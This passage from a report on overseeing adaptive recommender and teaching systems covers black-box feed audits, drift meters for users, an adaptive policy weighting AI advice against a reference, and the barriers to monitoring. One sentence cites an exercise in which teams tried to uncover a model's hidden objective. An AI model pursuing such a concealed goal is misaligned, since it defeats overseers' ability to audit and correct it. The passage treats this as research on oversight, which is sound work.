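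Researchers wrote these examples, with help from Meta's team in BlenderBot's case, so they do not show that operators will keep such logs themselves. A follow-up, *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023), concedes that Reward Reports fall short of tracking performance on key measures over time, and proposes adding standard benchmarks and continuous user feedback. It also cites China's register of algorithms as a warning. Two scholars who examined a partly published filing on a Weibo search feature found it so general that an outsider could have guessed its contents. A Reward Report could be just as uninformative if operators described their objectives that vaguely.

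### Audits without the code

An auditor can test a system's choices without knowing how it makes them. Cen and Shah designed such an audit in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020). It checks compliance with counterfactual rules, which require a feed to behave similarly when one specified input changes. One of their examples is a rule that left-leaning and right-leaning users should see similar medical articles about COVID-19.

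The audit has four steps:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the respect the rule covers. They can describe invented users.
2. Run both through the ranking software and collect $m$ items from each feed.
3. Estimate the make-up of the content that each input produces.
4. Flag the platform if the difference is larger than chance would plausibly explain.

If the auditor measures a single feature with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, the platform fails when

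$$\frac{(\hat\theta - \hat\theta')^2}{\sigma^2} \ \ge\ \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_1(1-\varepsilon).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta'$ are the two feeds' averages, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of flagging a platform that complies. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the factor $\chi^2_1$ is 3.84. Suppose each feed contains 50 articles, scored from −1 (against vaccination) to 1 (in favour), with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the averages differ by 0.2, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.154, so the platform fails.

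Cen and Shah show that, under their assumptions, if a platform passes this test, nobody could confidently tell from a user's decisions which of the two feeds that user had seen. The guarantee covers even a very gullible user. But it assumes many items, each drawn independently, whereas feeds often space out similar posts or posts by the same author.

An auditor can repeat the test after every update, since it does not depend on how the software works. The test alone does not detect drift, however, because it compares two users' feeds at the same moment. If dieting content rose from 10 to 35 per cent in both feeds, the feeds would stay alike and pass every time. The comparison has to include something that does not drift with the feed. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose a baseline feed, such as the chronological timeline.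 In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022), the auditor compares the filtered feed with a reference feed repeatedly over time.

A platform can also pass Cen and Shah's test by widening the spread of articles in both feeds, without bringing the averages closer together. At a standard deviation of 0.6, the left side of the inequality falls to 0.11, which is low enough to pass. Cen and Shah regard this as an advantage because it rewards platforms for showing both groups more varied content. But it could equally reward them for adding more extreme articles on both sides.

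### Showing users how the system has adapted

Users could do some of the monitoring themselves if the system showed them how it had changed. Mateescu proposes tools for three stages, which he calls observation, interpretation and correction. A timeline would show how a person's recommendations had changed, and a meter would warn when the recommendations were becoming too uniform. A what-if simulator would show the feed the person would have had if they had clicked on different items. Controls would let the person ask for more novelty or variety.

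A meter that read 10 per cent in week 1 and 35 per cent in week 12 would show the dieting user a rise that no single visit could reveal. Mateescu also suggests notices that attribute a trend to the user's own clicks. In the earlier example, such a notice would be only partly right, because the user's new history by itself added 10 of the 25 points and the rest required the new model. An accurate notice would also have to mention model updates.

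Mateescu has not tested these ideas on users. The operator would choose the categories on the meter, and people who enjoy a narrow feed may ignore it. Teachers have a stronger reason to look at this kind of information. If a line on the class screen showed that pupils now need three correct answers instead of two, teachers would not have to infer the change from the extra drill.

### Changing how much the system decides

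When monitoring shows a problem, the overseer can do more than keep the system or switch it off. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that continually adjusts how much weight an AI's recommendation gets:

$$u^{\text{executed}} = \alpha\, u^{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\, u^{\text{reference}}.$$

The reference is a recommendation from a method that the organisation has validated independently. With $\alpha = 0$ the organisation ignores the AI, and with $\alpha = 1$ it follows the AI completely. Dixon's examples come from finance, where an investor can average two portfolios. A school cannot average two exercises, but it could let the program pick 30 per cent of the exercises and take the rest from a fixed scheme of work.

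The policy lowers $\alpha$ as a measure called Belief-at-Risk rises. This measure equals $H(1+D)C$, where $H$ is the uncertainty about current conditions, $D$ is how far beliefs have moved since the last step, and $C$ is the expected loss. The AI's stated confidence has no effect on its own. When Dixon varied only that, $\alpha$ stayed the same. If the organisation is certain that conditions are bad, $H$ is 0 and so is Belief-at-Risk, no matter how large the expected loss. Other terms in the policy then have to restrain the AI.

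Dixon tested the policy mainly on synthetic data. The table gives average annual growth over 500 simulated runs for each kind of AI adviser.

| AI adviser | Reference only | AI only | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy avoided most of the damage from poor advisers but gave up between two thirds and three quarters of the extra growth from good ones. Dixon also compared it with five simpler rules, using a score that penalises reliance on the AI when risk is high. The policy came first in three of four conditions. In the fourth, where the AI was persistently poor, a rule that pulls decisions back towards the reference came first. The score favours the policy because it resembles the policy's own objective. The policy only tied for first with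 a rule based on the AI's stated confidence when they were ranked by investment return relative to risk.

In a replay of historical market data, Dixon degraded stored AI outputs and then gradually restored them. The policy responded to the improving evidence as Dixon intended, raising the AI's weight from 0.26 to 0.76. But the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon has not tried the policy on a live system.

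The idea is still attractive for a teaching program because a school can supply both a reference and an independent outcome. The school could reduce the program's share of exercises when paper test results begin to differ from the learner model's estimates. A platform would first have to agree with its overseer on what a good feed is.

### Access, cost and authority

Most of these measurements need data that only the operator has. A school can use dummy pupils to test a program's decisions but cannot read its parameters. An investigation can fail for lack of access. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed.

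More access also means less privacy. Following someone's feed for twelve weeks may reveal an eating disorder. An operator can reduce this risk by publishing only totals, but totals hide the few users whose feeds have changed most, and outsiders have to trust that the operator calculated them correctly. Audits with invented users avoid the privacy risk but cannot show how many real people have a particular kind of feed.

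Rao and colleagues also list money, computing power, a shortage of qualified staff and competitive pressure as barriers. A small school could limit its monitoring to two checks. Staff could log in as a dummy pupil each term and answer the same few dozen sequences of exercises, and they could compare one paper test with the program's estimates. These checks would detect a change in the mastery rule and a serious loss of accuracy, but not a problem confined to a few pupils.

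Once a measurement has consequences, operators have a reason to optimise for it. If a regulator limits dieting clips to 15 per cent of a feed, the feed may settle at 14.9 per cent and fill up with body-image clips that fall into another category. This can happen without bad faith if engineers keep whichever version passes the test. Keeping test cases secret and occasionally changing the categories makes such adjustments harder. Measuring users' well-being directly helps more, because shifting clips between categories does not improve it.

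Visible drift can also continue because nobody has the authority to judge it. One participant in NIST's workshops said organisations often had no clear plan for responding to anomalies they detected. In the diesel example, officials had the figures in May but still waited for complaints. An operator can avoid part of this problem by deciding before launch who receives an alarm, how soon they must respond and who can restore an earlier version.

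The person who can judge a change may still be unable to reverse it. A teacher may see that the new threshold wastes pupils' time, but only the vendor can change it. A contract could let the school demand the old settings back until the vendor justifies the new ones. A feed's operator can reverse an update within hours, but may be earning money from the drift. People who use the feed for free usually have no such contract, so they depend on the operator or a regulator to act on the alarm.
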